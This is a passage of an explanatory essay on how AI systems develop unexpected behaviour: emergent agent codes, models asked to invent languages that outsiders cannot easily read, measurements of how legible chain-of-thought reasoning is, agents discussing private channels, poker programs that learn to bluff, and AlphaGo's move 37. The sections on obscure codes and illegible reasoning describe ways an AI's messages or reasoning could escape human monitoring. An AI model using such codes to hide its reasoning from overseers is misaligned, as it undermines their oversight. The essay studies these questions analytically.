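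The bots trained on 80 per cent of the objects, learned to answer perfectly for those, and were then tested on the rest. When each bot had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. Some objects had more than one pair. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. This code had no entry for objects missing from training, and the bots got both attributes right for only 25.6 per cent of the new objects.

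Kottur and colleagues then cut the questioner to three symbols, one for each attribute, and the answerer to twelve, one for each value. The bots found another untidy code, in which the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. They scored 38.5 per cent on new objects. Finally, the researchers left the answerer with four symbols and erased its memory between questions. Now each question symbol stood for one attribute, and each answer symbol stood for one value of the attribute asked about. Linguists call such a code compositional, because the meaning of the whole comes from the meanings of the parts. The score on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent.

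The reward was the same each time, but the bots had fewer and fewer spare messages. Two answers chosen from 64 symbols can form 4,096 combinations, far more than 64 objects need. Two chosen from twelve can form 144, still more than the sixteen pairs of values that any one question might involve. Two chosen from four can form exactly sixteen. Without a memory, the answerer also could not give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The researchers got a readable code by making unreadable ones hard to use, but they still could not have known in advance what each symbol would mean, since there are 6 × 24³ = 82,944 ways to assign the meanings.

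A few months earlier, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, had reached a compositional code by adding to the reward. Their agents moved around a simulated flat world with coloured landmarks. An agent might have the private goal of getting another agent to a particular landmark, and all of them shared one reward. They could use up to twenty symbols. Each time an agent used symbol k, the reward included the term

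log( nₖ / (α + n − 1) )

where nₖ is how often the agents had used that symbol, n is how often they had used any symbol, and α is a constant. Using a symbol that accounts for half of all messages costs about 0.7 (with natural logarithms), while one that accounts for a hundredth costs about 4.6. Popular symbols therefore became more popular, and synonyms tended to die out. Another term rewarded the agents for predicting each other's goals.

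The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and, in larger groups, agents. A typical message was two symbols, which the researchers labelled GOTO and GREEN. GOTO usually came first, because the listener could start towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. In worlds with only one landmark, the agents had no symbol for it. Both habits make sense given the task, and a careful reader of the rules might have predicted them.

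The agents also coordinated without symbols. When Mordatch and Abbeel disabled the messages but let agents see where others were looking, an agent would look at the landmark it meant. If it could not show its gaze, it went to the landmark to guide the other agent there. If the other agent could not see it, the first agent pushed it. Someone trying to stop the agents from coordinating would have had to anticipate the pushing as well as remove the symbols.

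### Wasteful codes and ignored messages

A reward for being understood does not automatically favour short messages, so the codes that AI agents invent can be inefficient. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained two networks, a speaker and a listener, on a signalling game with 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others. In human languages, common words tend to be short, but the networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, the average length was 29.4, compared with 2.3 for the most economical code. Accounts of invented languages still often describe them as efficient. Kahn, for example, writes that Facebook's bots settled on theirs because it was the most efficient way to negotiate with another bot.

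The researchers traced this to the listener. Even before training, long messages left its network in states that differed more from one another than short messages did, so long messages were easier to tell apart, and the speaker wasn't penalized for length. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols and common inputs got shorter messages, although fewer runs succeeded.

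The long messages also repeated the same symbol over and over, much more than its overall frequency would explain. Chaabouni and colleagues did not determine the cause. But they analysed only runs in which the listener identified more than 99 per cent of the inputs, so repetition is poor evidence that communication has broken down.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a message with a clear pattern must be communicating something. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games in which both saw a table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. When the table stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When it changed every round, one agent's symbol clearly indicated what it was about to do. The researchers measured this with

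Σ p(a, m) · log( p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) )

summed over actions a and messages m, which is zero if an agent's messages give no information about its actions. In the smallest games it came to 0.202.

Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random symbols before anyone received them. The measure was 0.198, practically the same as before, even though the original messages could not have influenced anyone. The pattern was a side effect of using a single network to produce both the action and the message. The network's internal numbers already separated the situations by the action to take, so the messages tended to separate them too. With separate networks for the two jobs, the measure dropped to 0.028.

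The ordinary agents mostly ignored each other as well. Changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, probably because the payoff table already contained what the agent needed. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing a message and checking whether the listener acts differently. The same test could have shown whether "to me to me to me" carried any information in Facebook's transcript.

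If a listener does respond, its actions can help an outsider read the code. Cope and McBurney used a game in which a speaker knows the goal's position on a grid and a listener has to walk there. If a sensible listener hears a message and moves right twice and then up, the goal cannot be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. Each further use of the same message can rule out more squares. They trained a network to make such inferences from messages and movements, without seeing the goal or where the listener started. On a grid of 25 squares, the network found the exact meaning of 12 messages, was one step off for another 12, and was two steps off for one.

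These conditions made the code easier to decipher. Cope and McBurney made it up themselves, with one fixed message for each square, and the network had a good model of how the listener moved. Deciphering would be much harder if meanings depended on context, or if the messages were about things that no visible action revealed.

### Asking models for a new language

Modern language models have already learned human languages, so they can create a code by altering words they know. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues tested four models that process both images and text, released in 2024 or 2025. A sender described one of ten pictures, and a receiver had to pick it out. The researchers did no training and changed only the instructions, which asked for ordinary language, a concise new language, or a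 new language that an uninformed observer would find hard to understand.

GPT-4o, playing with a copy of itself, identified 97 per cent of flags from ordinary-language descriptions of up to 100 words. When limited to one word, it identified 78 per cent, and 46 per cent of its words for flags were new, such as "blorple". Another model, Qwen, invented no words under the same limit. When asked for a concise language, GPT-4o identified 89 per cent of flags from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary language of similar length.

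Fifteen people then tried to match GPT-4o's descriptions to flags without seeing its dictionary. Random guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time.

| Language requested | Length limit | People | GPT-4o without the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Five words | 85% | 97% |
| Concise | One word | 43% | 71% |
| Hard for outsiders | Five words | 31% | 53% |

The people did much worse with the invented languages but still did better than chance, because words like "tribar" contain recognizable pieces. The shorter limit, rather than the new vocabulary, may have caused part of the fall from 85 to 43 per cent. The last row shows that a model can write obscurely when asked, which is weak evidence about what it would do unasked.

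Two pairs of agents that learned the signalling game separately would rarely arrive at the same code, but copies of a language model tend to choose similar codes because they have learned the same associations from the same texts. In one of the study's tests of the obscure language, the sender and receiver were copies of GPT-4o that each made up a dictionary without seeing the other's. They matched 71 per cent of the flags, compared with 53 per cent for a copy that treated the messages as ordinary language. The figure was 43 per cent when the receiver was Qwen, using its own dictionary. Someone with a copy of the sender can therefore guess its code better than the 3,628,800 possibilities would suggest.

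### When a model writes for itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the reward depends only on the final answer, odd phrases can catch on in the reasoning, as they could between two bargaining bots, because the model reads its own text and is also learning. But the reward does not favour leaving human language either, and the model starts training with a strong tendency to write like the human text it has learned to imitate.

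Sometimes the drift is towards a human language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes how this kind of training shifts a model's reasoning into the language it knows best, usually English, especially on difficult problems. An extra reward for staying in the right language helped only partly and somewhat reduced performance.

OpenAI's model o3 produced stranger text in its reasoning, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", a phrase quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, because it repeats a word, and compares it to language drift. Drift is a plausible explanation, but one quoted phrase cannot establish how common such text was or what caused it.

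Broader measurements found mostly readable reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade reasoning from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (entirely clear). They tested five models on difficult problems and kept only the correct answers. Average scores ranged from 97.3 per cent of the maximum for Qwen3 to 99.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no text scored below 2. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. When the researchers scrambled or encoded the texts, scores fell to between 0 and 50 per cent, which shows that the grader could give low marks. They could test only models whose full reasoning they could see, which excluded o3.

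An earlier experiment had found a lot of gibberish in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated it with a different company hosting the model. Illegibility scores averaged 2.28 and never exceeded 5, where 7 or more meant highly illegible. The model also answered more questions correctly than in the original run, which suggests that the first company had set it up badly. The original experimenter found this convincing but replied that unreadable text might still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more.

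Studies also define readability differently. Emmons and colleagues do not penalize a text for rambling or for trying wrong approaches first. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) penalizes length, repetition and changes of direction, and also tests whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from partway through. A long, meandering argument in plain English could score well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither measure shows whether the text matches the calculation that produced the answer. Checking that requires looking at the network's internal activity.

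### Talking about a secret language

The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote about private channels in language anyone could read. They were probably imitating their training texts rather than responding to a reward. Kahn points to science fiction and to sites such as Reddit, where people often suggest moving a conversation to private messages. A forecaster would have learned more from those texts than from any reward.

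One post could also set off others. An agent replying to a post about robot consciousness had that post in its input, which made it likely to write more on the subject. Some of the evidence was not the agents' own work. Kahn reports that a researcher looked into the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication. The researcher linked two of them to people marketing messaging apps for AI and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

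Kahn expects private codes to become likely if developers build agents that keep learning through reinforcement while they work with other agents. The signalling experiments support this for cases where the agents need to share information and nothing ties them to human language. But agents that learn from each other don't always develop a private code. Copies of GPT-3.5 that learned by bargaining with each other kept to English that people could understand.

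## Why did a poker program bluff when nobody told it to?

In the signalling games, both players gained when a message was clear. In two-player poker, one player's winnings are the other's losses, so clear messages cost money. If a player bets only with strong hands, an alert opponent will fold to every bet. A bluff is a bet with a weak hand that aims to make a better hand fold. A player can work out how often to bluff from the sizes of the pot and the bet, without using psychology.

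### The arithmetic of a bluff

In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a simple case with one round of betting left. The bettor knows whether her hand is certain to win or certain to lose, but the caller does not. The pot holds an amount P. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet an amount B. If she bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in B as well, in which case the better hand takes the pot and both bets.

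Suppose a fraction x of the bets are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand, so on average it earns

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

Folding earns nothing. If the average is above zero, the caller should always call, and if it is below zero, he should always fold. The bettor leaves him nothing to gain either way when the average is exactly zero, which happens at

x = B / (P + 2B)

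The caller can do the same to the bettor. A bluff wins P if he folds and loses B if he calls. If he calls a fraction c of the time, a bluff earns (1 − c)P − cB on average, which is zero at

c = P / (P + B)

If the pot is 1 and the bet is 1, a third of the bettor's bets should be bluffs, and the caller should call half the time. The caller can work out how often to call without knowing how often the bettor has the winning hand.

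To show the effect of these fractions, the table gives the bettor's total takings over 24 deals in which she gets six winners and 18 losers.

| Bettor's strategy | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bets the six winners only | 6 | 12 |
| Also bluffs with three losers | 9 | 9 |
| Also bluffs with all 18 losers | 24 | −6 |

A caller who knows the bettor's strategy will choose whichever column is worse for the bettor. Against that caller, an honest bettor wins 6 and one who always bluffs loses 6. A bettor who bluffs with three of her 18 losing hands wins 9 whatever the caller does. Her strategy and that of a caller who calls half the time form an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its toughest opponent than perfect play would do against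 its own. Over these 24 deals, exploitability is 3 for honest betting and 15 for constant bluffing.

The bigger the bet, the more often the bettor can bluff. If she puts 10,000 into a pot of 200, the caller has to risk 10,000 to win 10,200, so calling pays only if at least 49.5 per cent of such bets are bluffs. The bettor can therefore make almost one bluff for every winner, and the caller should call only about 2 per cent of the time. Over the same 24 deals, she could bluff with nearly six losers and collect almost twelve pots, compared with nine for a pot-sized bet. Ferguson and Ferguson cite Cutler's 1976 result that betting less than the maximum is a mistake in this model, unless winners are so common that the caller should always fold.

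Real poker hands are rarely certain to win, so a player who bets 10,000 to win 200 may run into a better hand. Mathematicians have also studied models with hands of every strength, and found bluffing in them long before computers could play well. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace the work back to a 1938 book by Émile Borel and a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In von Neumann's model, each player puts in one unit and gets a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. If the only bet allowed is the size of the pot, the first player should bet with any hand above 7/9 or below 1/9, so a third of the bets are again bluffs. The first player bluffs with the worst hands because a middling hand can still win the pot if nobody bets.

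In 1959, Newman studied a simplified poker game in which the first player could bet any amount. In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy give his solution, which includes bets of every size. By its formulas, the player should bet more than the pot with about 18 per cent of all hands, and more than ten times the pot with about one hand in 150. Roughly half of the bets in that last group are bluffs. They add that this strategy reveals a lot about the player's hand and would work badly if the opponent could raise. So theorists already knew about enormous bets, but only in a game much simpler than the one people play.

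### How a bluff appears in self-play

Nobody gave Libratus these formulas. It learned most of its strategy by playing against itself and keeping a running total of regrets, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, define the regret for an action as what it would have earned minus what the chosen action earned, with the other player's choice unchanged. In a one-dollar game of rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock against paper loses the dollar. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Regret matching then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring totals below zero. After this one round, it would choose paper with probability one third and scissors with probability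 two thirds.

The same method produces a bluff in Kuhn poker, a tiny game that Neller and Lanctot use as their example. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player passes or bets another chip. After a bet, the opponent either matches it or gives up. After a pass, the opponent can also pass or bet, and if the opponent bets, the first player either matches it or gives up. If nobody gives up, the higher card wins.

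In this example, a program plays both sides and at first chooses every action with equal probability. The first player holds the 1, which cannot win if the players compare cards.

If the program bets, half the time the opponent gives up and the program wins 1 chip, and half the time the opponent matches and the program loses 2. Betting therefore loses an average of 0.5 chips. If the program passes, half the time the opponent also passes and the program loses 1 chip. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the program, still choosing at random, loses either 1 chip by giving up or 2 by matching. Passing therefore loses an average of 1.25 chips.

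Betting and passing equally often earned −0.875 chips on average. The regret for betting is −0.5 − (−0.875) = 0.375, and the regret for passing is −0.375. Only betting has a positive total regret, so in the next round the program will bet every time it holds the 1. One update is enough to make a program that played at random start bluffing, and the calculation uses only chips won and lost.

The program now bluffs far too often, and the next update reduces this. The opponent's side has also learned from the first round. With a 2 or a 3, it now matches every bet, and it bets whenever the first player passes. A bluff therefore loses 2 chips, while passing and then giving up would lose 1. The regret for passing rises by 1 to 0.625, while the regret for betting stays at 0.375, so the program will next bet the 1 with a probability of 37.5 per cent.

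The full method, counterfactual regret minimisation, also weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that decision. In this example the weights are equal, so they cancel out. The probabilities keep swinging from round to round, and Neller and Lanctot warn against using the final strategy. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies approaches an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a bet puts 1 chip into a pot of 2, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs. A second player who always bets the 3 after a pass should therefore bet the 1 a third of the time.

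Some researchers have still found the result startling. In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained neural networks to play the card game Lerpa and wrote that, "astoundingly enough", the players learned to bluff. In their example, a player with weak cards stayed in and another with good cards folded. The researchers dealt the same cards repeatedly until the player with weak cards, who kept losing to a third hand, gave up. The player with good cards immediately began to play. Because this example uses only one hand, it is weak evidence that the players bluffed in general.

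An early version of the learner in Hurwitz and Marwala's experiment lost some chips, learned that it lost nothing by folding, and stopped playing altogether. They had to force it to play its first 200 hands. Even when a reward makes bluffing worthwhile, some learning methods may not discover it.

### How Libratus worked

Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player can bet any whole number of dollars up to the $20,000 in front of them. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ situations where a player must make a decision, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker, and no computer could go through them all even once.

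Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, began with a smaller, simplified version of poker. They allowed only certain bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based roughly on those used by earlier poker programs. An algorithm chose some of the bet sizes for early in the game. The simplified game kept every hand separate in the first two rounds, but another algorithm grouped similar hands in the last two. It sorted the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million.

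The program then played this smaller game against itself, without using any records of human play. It used a faster version of regret minimisation that often skipped actions with very poor totals. This produced the blueprint, a strategy that gives probabilities for the available actions in each situation.

During a real hand, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint for the first two rounds. From the third round on, and sometimes earlier, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, which the researchers call a subgame. A poker program can't do this from the current position alone, as a chess program can, because the right number of bluffs depends on which other hands it would have played the same way and on what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier.

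Older programs had dealt with this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far, which an opponent could exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method. While solving a subgame, it let an imaginary opponent choose, for each hand they might hold, whether to play on against the new strategy or accept what that hand was worth under the blueprint. This pushed Libratus towards a new strategy that was at least as good as the old one against every possible hand. If a real opponent bet an amount that the smaller game did not include, Libratus solved a new subgame that included that exact bet.

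In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size it knew, which left small errors for opponents to find. Each night, it picked three first-round bet sizes and calculated how to respond to them. It favoured sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any it already knew. Spice and Allen report in *Libratus builds substantial lead in Brains vs. AI competition* that by the halfway point, the professional Jimmy Chou was saying that "the bot gets better and better every day".

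Sandholm and Brown (2017) explained in a public question session, *Science AMA Series*, that the program used the professionals' bets only to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill, and that the repairs would have worked against anyone. It never looked at the players' cards, even after they had revealed them.

Brown and Sandholm's paper describes no neural network in Libratus, although Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call it a neural-network-based agent. The only one the paper mentions is in a rival program, described in *DeepStack* (2017), which used it to estimate how a hand would turn out without calculating to the end. In an online experiment, DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game. Whether a program relies on a neural network affects how much its designers can know about its play. Anyone with access to the blueprint could look up the odds for an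 early decision in Libratus, much as Michie could count the beads in a box.

Libratus played four specialists in January 2017, over 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won an average of $14.70 a hand, or 147 thousandths of the big blind, a compulsory bet of $100. Its winnings totaled about $1.8 million in chips. A player who folded every hand to an opponent who always bet would lose $75 a hand. Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002, meaning luck alone would very rarely produce such a result. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

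### What the professionals did not expect

Bluffing surprised few of the people involved in the match. Before it began, Carnegie Mellon University's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* reported the view of Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, that Libratus could win only if it could bluff and mislead its opponents. (Whether a bluff that the rules allow counts as deception is a separate question.)

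Libratus's bet sizes were much stranger. According to Sandholm and Brown, people usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. In a later interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalled bets well above that range, of around 10,000 dollars into pots of 100 or 200. In the simple model, bluffs could still make up almost 49 per cent of bets at twenty times the pot, and the opponent should call less than 5 per cent of the time. The results are similar for the larger bets Brown recalled.

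Brown remembered professionals spending five minutes on such decisions, sometimes with the second-best possible hand. Strong players had mostly avoided making very large bets because they associated them with bad players who went all in for no reason. Brown said these bets became much more popular in high-stakes games after the match.

Libratus also used many bet sizes in the same situation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes Dong Kim, the most successful of the four professionals, who thought it mixed 10 or 15 sizes where people use one or two. He had previously thought that some of these sizes made no sense in the situations where Libratus used them. He added that doing this correctly would be too complicated for a person. Each size needs its own balance of strong hands and bluffs, or an opponent can learn something from it.

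Pluribus, a six-player poker program that Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook, produced another surprise in 2019. A "donk bet" is a bet that opens a round by a player who only called at the end of the previous one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) explains that most people consider it a weak move. Pluribus made such bets far more often than the professionals it beat.

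But Pluribus also came to follow an old piece of poker advice, which is to avoid "limping", or entering a hand by just matching the big blind. Facebook AI (2019) reports that Pluribus tried limping early in self-play and gradually stopped, except in the one position where the rules have already made the player put in half the amount. It had not learned from human games, so this is independent support for the advice. Someone who predicted Pluribus's play from the habits of good players would have been right about limping and wrong about donk bets.

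Theory could predict the program's general style of play better than the details. Anyone who knew von Neumann's model could have predicted that a strong poker program would bluff, often with weak hands. The equilibrium calculations also showed that it would need to mix its actions at random, and Newman's solution suggested that very large bets might be worthwhile. But nobody could work out from these results which bet sizes Libratus would use in a particular situation, or how often. In the full game, cards are still to come, both players have private information, and the best frequencies in one situation depend on the strategy everywhere else. The designers knew which bet sizes they had put into the smaller game, but they had to run the calculation to find out how the program would use them.

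Even then, they would know only the odds of each action, because Libratus, unlike AlphaZero in its matches, deliberately chose between actions at random. Starting with the first subgame it solved in each hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 per cent, so the professionals kept facing slightly different bets.

### Random actions and a limit on losses

In rock-paper-scissors, a player's average result can be predictable even when their moves are not. If a player chooses each gesture at random with a probability of one third, nobody can guess the next one better than chance, so no opponent can win on average. This is true however clever the opponent is, and even if the player announces the strategy in advance.

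The professionals came close to having that advantage against Libratus. Each evening they received a log of the cards it had held in every hand that day, including those it folded, which opponents normally don't see. Brown called this "golden information" in a source cited by Dharna and colleagues, but the players still lost.

Playing more predictably can weaken a program even when its results seem to improve. Brown and Sandholm tested the blueprint alone against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, and it lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 15. When they removed actions that the blueprint rarely chose in the later rounds, it won by 18, give or take 21. They warn that removing such actions makes a program easier to exploit, because an opponent can adapt to its more predictable play. The full version of Libratus did not remove rare actions in those rounds, and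 it won by 63, give or take 28.

Exploitability is hard to measure because it requires calculating the best possible reply to the whole strategy. Brown and Sandholm could do this exactly for three small versions of poker. They compared a blueprint alone with two ways of re-solving the final round during play. "Unsafe" solving assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint, while "safe" solving gives the imaginary opponent a choice. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better.

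| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving worked best in the small game, but in the large one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. Earlier forms of safe solving had also done worse than unsafe solving in matches between programs. A programmer who looked only at match results could therefore have picked the more exploitable method.

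Brown and Sandholm proved a limit for safe solving that holds against every opponent. For each hand the opponent might hold, let v be the most that hand could earn if the program played the subgame as well as possible. The program does not know v, so it uses an estimate e that is off by at most Δ. For any strategy the program considers, a hand's margin is e minus what the hand could earn against that strategy. The program chooses the strategy whose smallest margin is largest.

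The best possible strategy has a margin of e − v for each hand, which is never less than −Δ, so the chosen strategy's smallest margin must also be at least −Δ. This means no hand can earn more than e + Δ against it, and since e is at most v + Δ, no hand can earn more than v + 2Δ. Brown and Sandholm's theorem extends this to the whole game, where the program's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than if it had played its subgames in the best possible way. If every estimate is right to within 5 thousandths of a big blind, their errors can add at most 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the loss.

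Because the proof does not require anyone to predict either player's bets, it covers future opponents and bluffs that nobody has thought of. But it applies to the average loss, so Libratus could still lose its whole $20,000 in one hand.

The theorem's guarantee for the real Libratus is also limited. Nobody could calculate Δ for a game with 10¹⁶¹ decisions, so the most that Libratus could lose on average is unknown. The theorem's comparison is with the best play in the subgames, so it does not account for any mistakes in the blueprint's early rounds. And when Libratus first reached the third round of a hand, it used unsafe solving once instead of the safe method, because this worked well in practice and needed less advance calculation.

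A strategy that is excellent in the simplified game can also be poor in the real one. Brown and Sandholm built a test game with three bet sizes and gave the program a simplified version with only two. When the program rounded the missing size to a familiar one, a perfect opponent could win an average of 1.465 big blinds per hand from it. Solving a new subgame for the actual bet, with the safe method, reduced this to 0.119. A perfect opponent inside the simplified game could not have exploited the program's bluffing nearly as much, because the losses came from the bet that game left out.

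With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose. Facebook AI illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any of the infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements is an equilibrium. If three players each calculate one separately and take their own place in it, the three places will probably not be evenly spaced, and a player may end up right next to someone else even though everyone followed an equilibrium strategy. In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but at a table of six, the combined choices of several opponents can make that player lose.

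Pluribus therefore had no guarantee of this kind. Before acting, it calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not give away its actual hand. It also considered a few ways each player might continue, in case opponents changed strategy later in the hand. These precautions made it harder to exploit, but nobody proved how much it could lose. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, say that Pluribus's search method "is not theoretically sound" and may do extremely poorly in some cases, although it tends to do better in practice.

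The evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, it won an average of 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a correction for lucky cards. The standard error was 25 thousandths, and the P value was 0.028. This is reasonably good evidence that Pluribus is better than those professionals, but it is much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. No number of hands against them could show how Pluribus would do against the worst possible group of opponents.

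## Where did AlphaGo's move 37 come from?

Both players in Go can see the whole board, so neither can bluff about the position. They take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Go is difficult because of its size. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a game has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Their paper describes AlphaGo, which they built at DeepMind.

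In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press that stone towards the edge. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from a very young age to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, where the traditional objection is that it gives the opponent too much secure territory along the edge.

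Silver recalled that players were so shocked they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, paused when he saw the move. Marc Lanctot, who was there, remembers that they spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" until he saw the move, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

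AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the win to the pattern the stone helped form in the middle of the board. One game is weak evidence for that, because AlphaGo won the match 4–1 and might well have won this game with an ordinary move too.

### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo had one neural network that imitated human players. Given a position, it produced a probability for each legal move. It learned from 28.4 million positions in games between strong players on an internet Go server. In positions it had not trained on, its first choice matched the human move 57 per cent of the time.

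A second network began as a copy of the imitation network and improved through reinforcement learning, playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After a day and about 1.28 million games, it beat the original more than 80 per cent of the time.

The value network estimated who was winning. When Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated more than 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

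The search combined these judgements. AlphaGo averaged two scores for the position that each simulated continuation reached. One came from the value network, and the other from a rollout, in which a fast, crude policy played the game to the end. Like AlphaZero in its matches, AlphaGo then played the move that the search had visited most often.

The search made the program much stronger. The imitation network alone scored 1,517 on the researchers' rating scale, while the full program on one machine scored 2,890. A lead of 230 points on that scale means winning about 79 per cent of games.

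The network trained to imitate human players suggested which moves AlphaGo's search should examine first, even though the self-taught network was stronger. The imitation network worked better in this role, and the researchers guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The self-taught network played the games from which the value network learned to evaluate positions.

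The program that faced Lee was slightly different. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it had larger networks and that its value network learned from fast games AlphaGo had played against itself. The researchers repeated this process several times.

### How the search reaches an unlikely move

At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest total of

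Q + c · P · √n / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the move so far, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior probability, which comes from the imitation network. N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and n is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c, which was 5 in the published version, controls how widely the search explores.

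The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. It grows as n rises and shrinks each time the search visits the move.

Suppose a move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the search has not tried it in 100,000 simulations. Its bonus is then 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.16. The move has no evaluation yet, so this example sets its Q to 0, as AlphaGo's successor did for untried moves.

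Now suppose the favourite has a prior of 50 per cent, an average evaluation of 0.14 and 60,000 visits. Its bonus has shrunk to 5 × 0.5 × 316 / 60,001, or about 0.01, so its total is about 0.15. The unlikely move's total is slightly higher, so the next simulation tries that move.

That visit halves the unlikely move's bonus to 0.08. If the evaluation is 0.05, the total is 0.13 and the search goes back to the favourite. If it is 0.25, the total is 0.33 and the search immediately tries the move again. By the 99th visit the bonus is below 0.002 and the choice depends almost entirely on how good the resulting positions look, so a low prior delays a move but strong evaluations can still get it chosen.

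The delay can still decide which move AlphaGo plays. In this example, the newly tried move would need more than 60,000 visits to replace the favourite as the most visited move. The match version of AlphaGo searched for longer when the most visited move was not the one with the highest value. It also kept the useful part of its search from one turn to the next, and continued searching while its opponent was thinking. For a move with a prior of one in a million, though, the bonus would take a billion simulations to reach 0.16, so in practice the search never tries some legal moves.

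### What the figure of 1 in 10,000 measures

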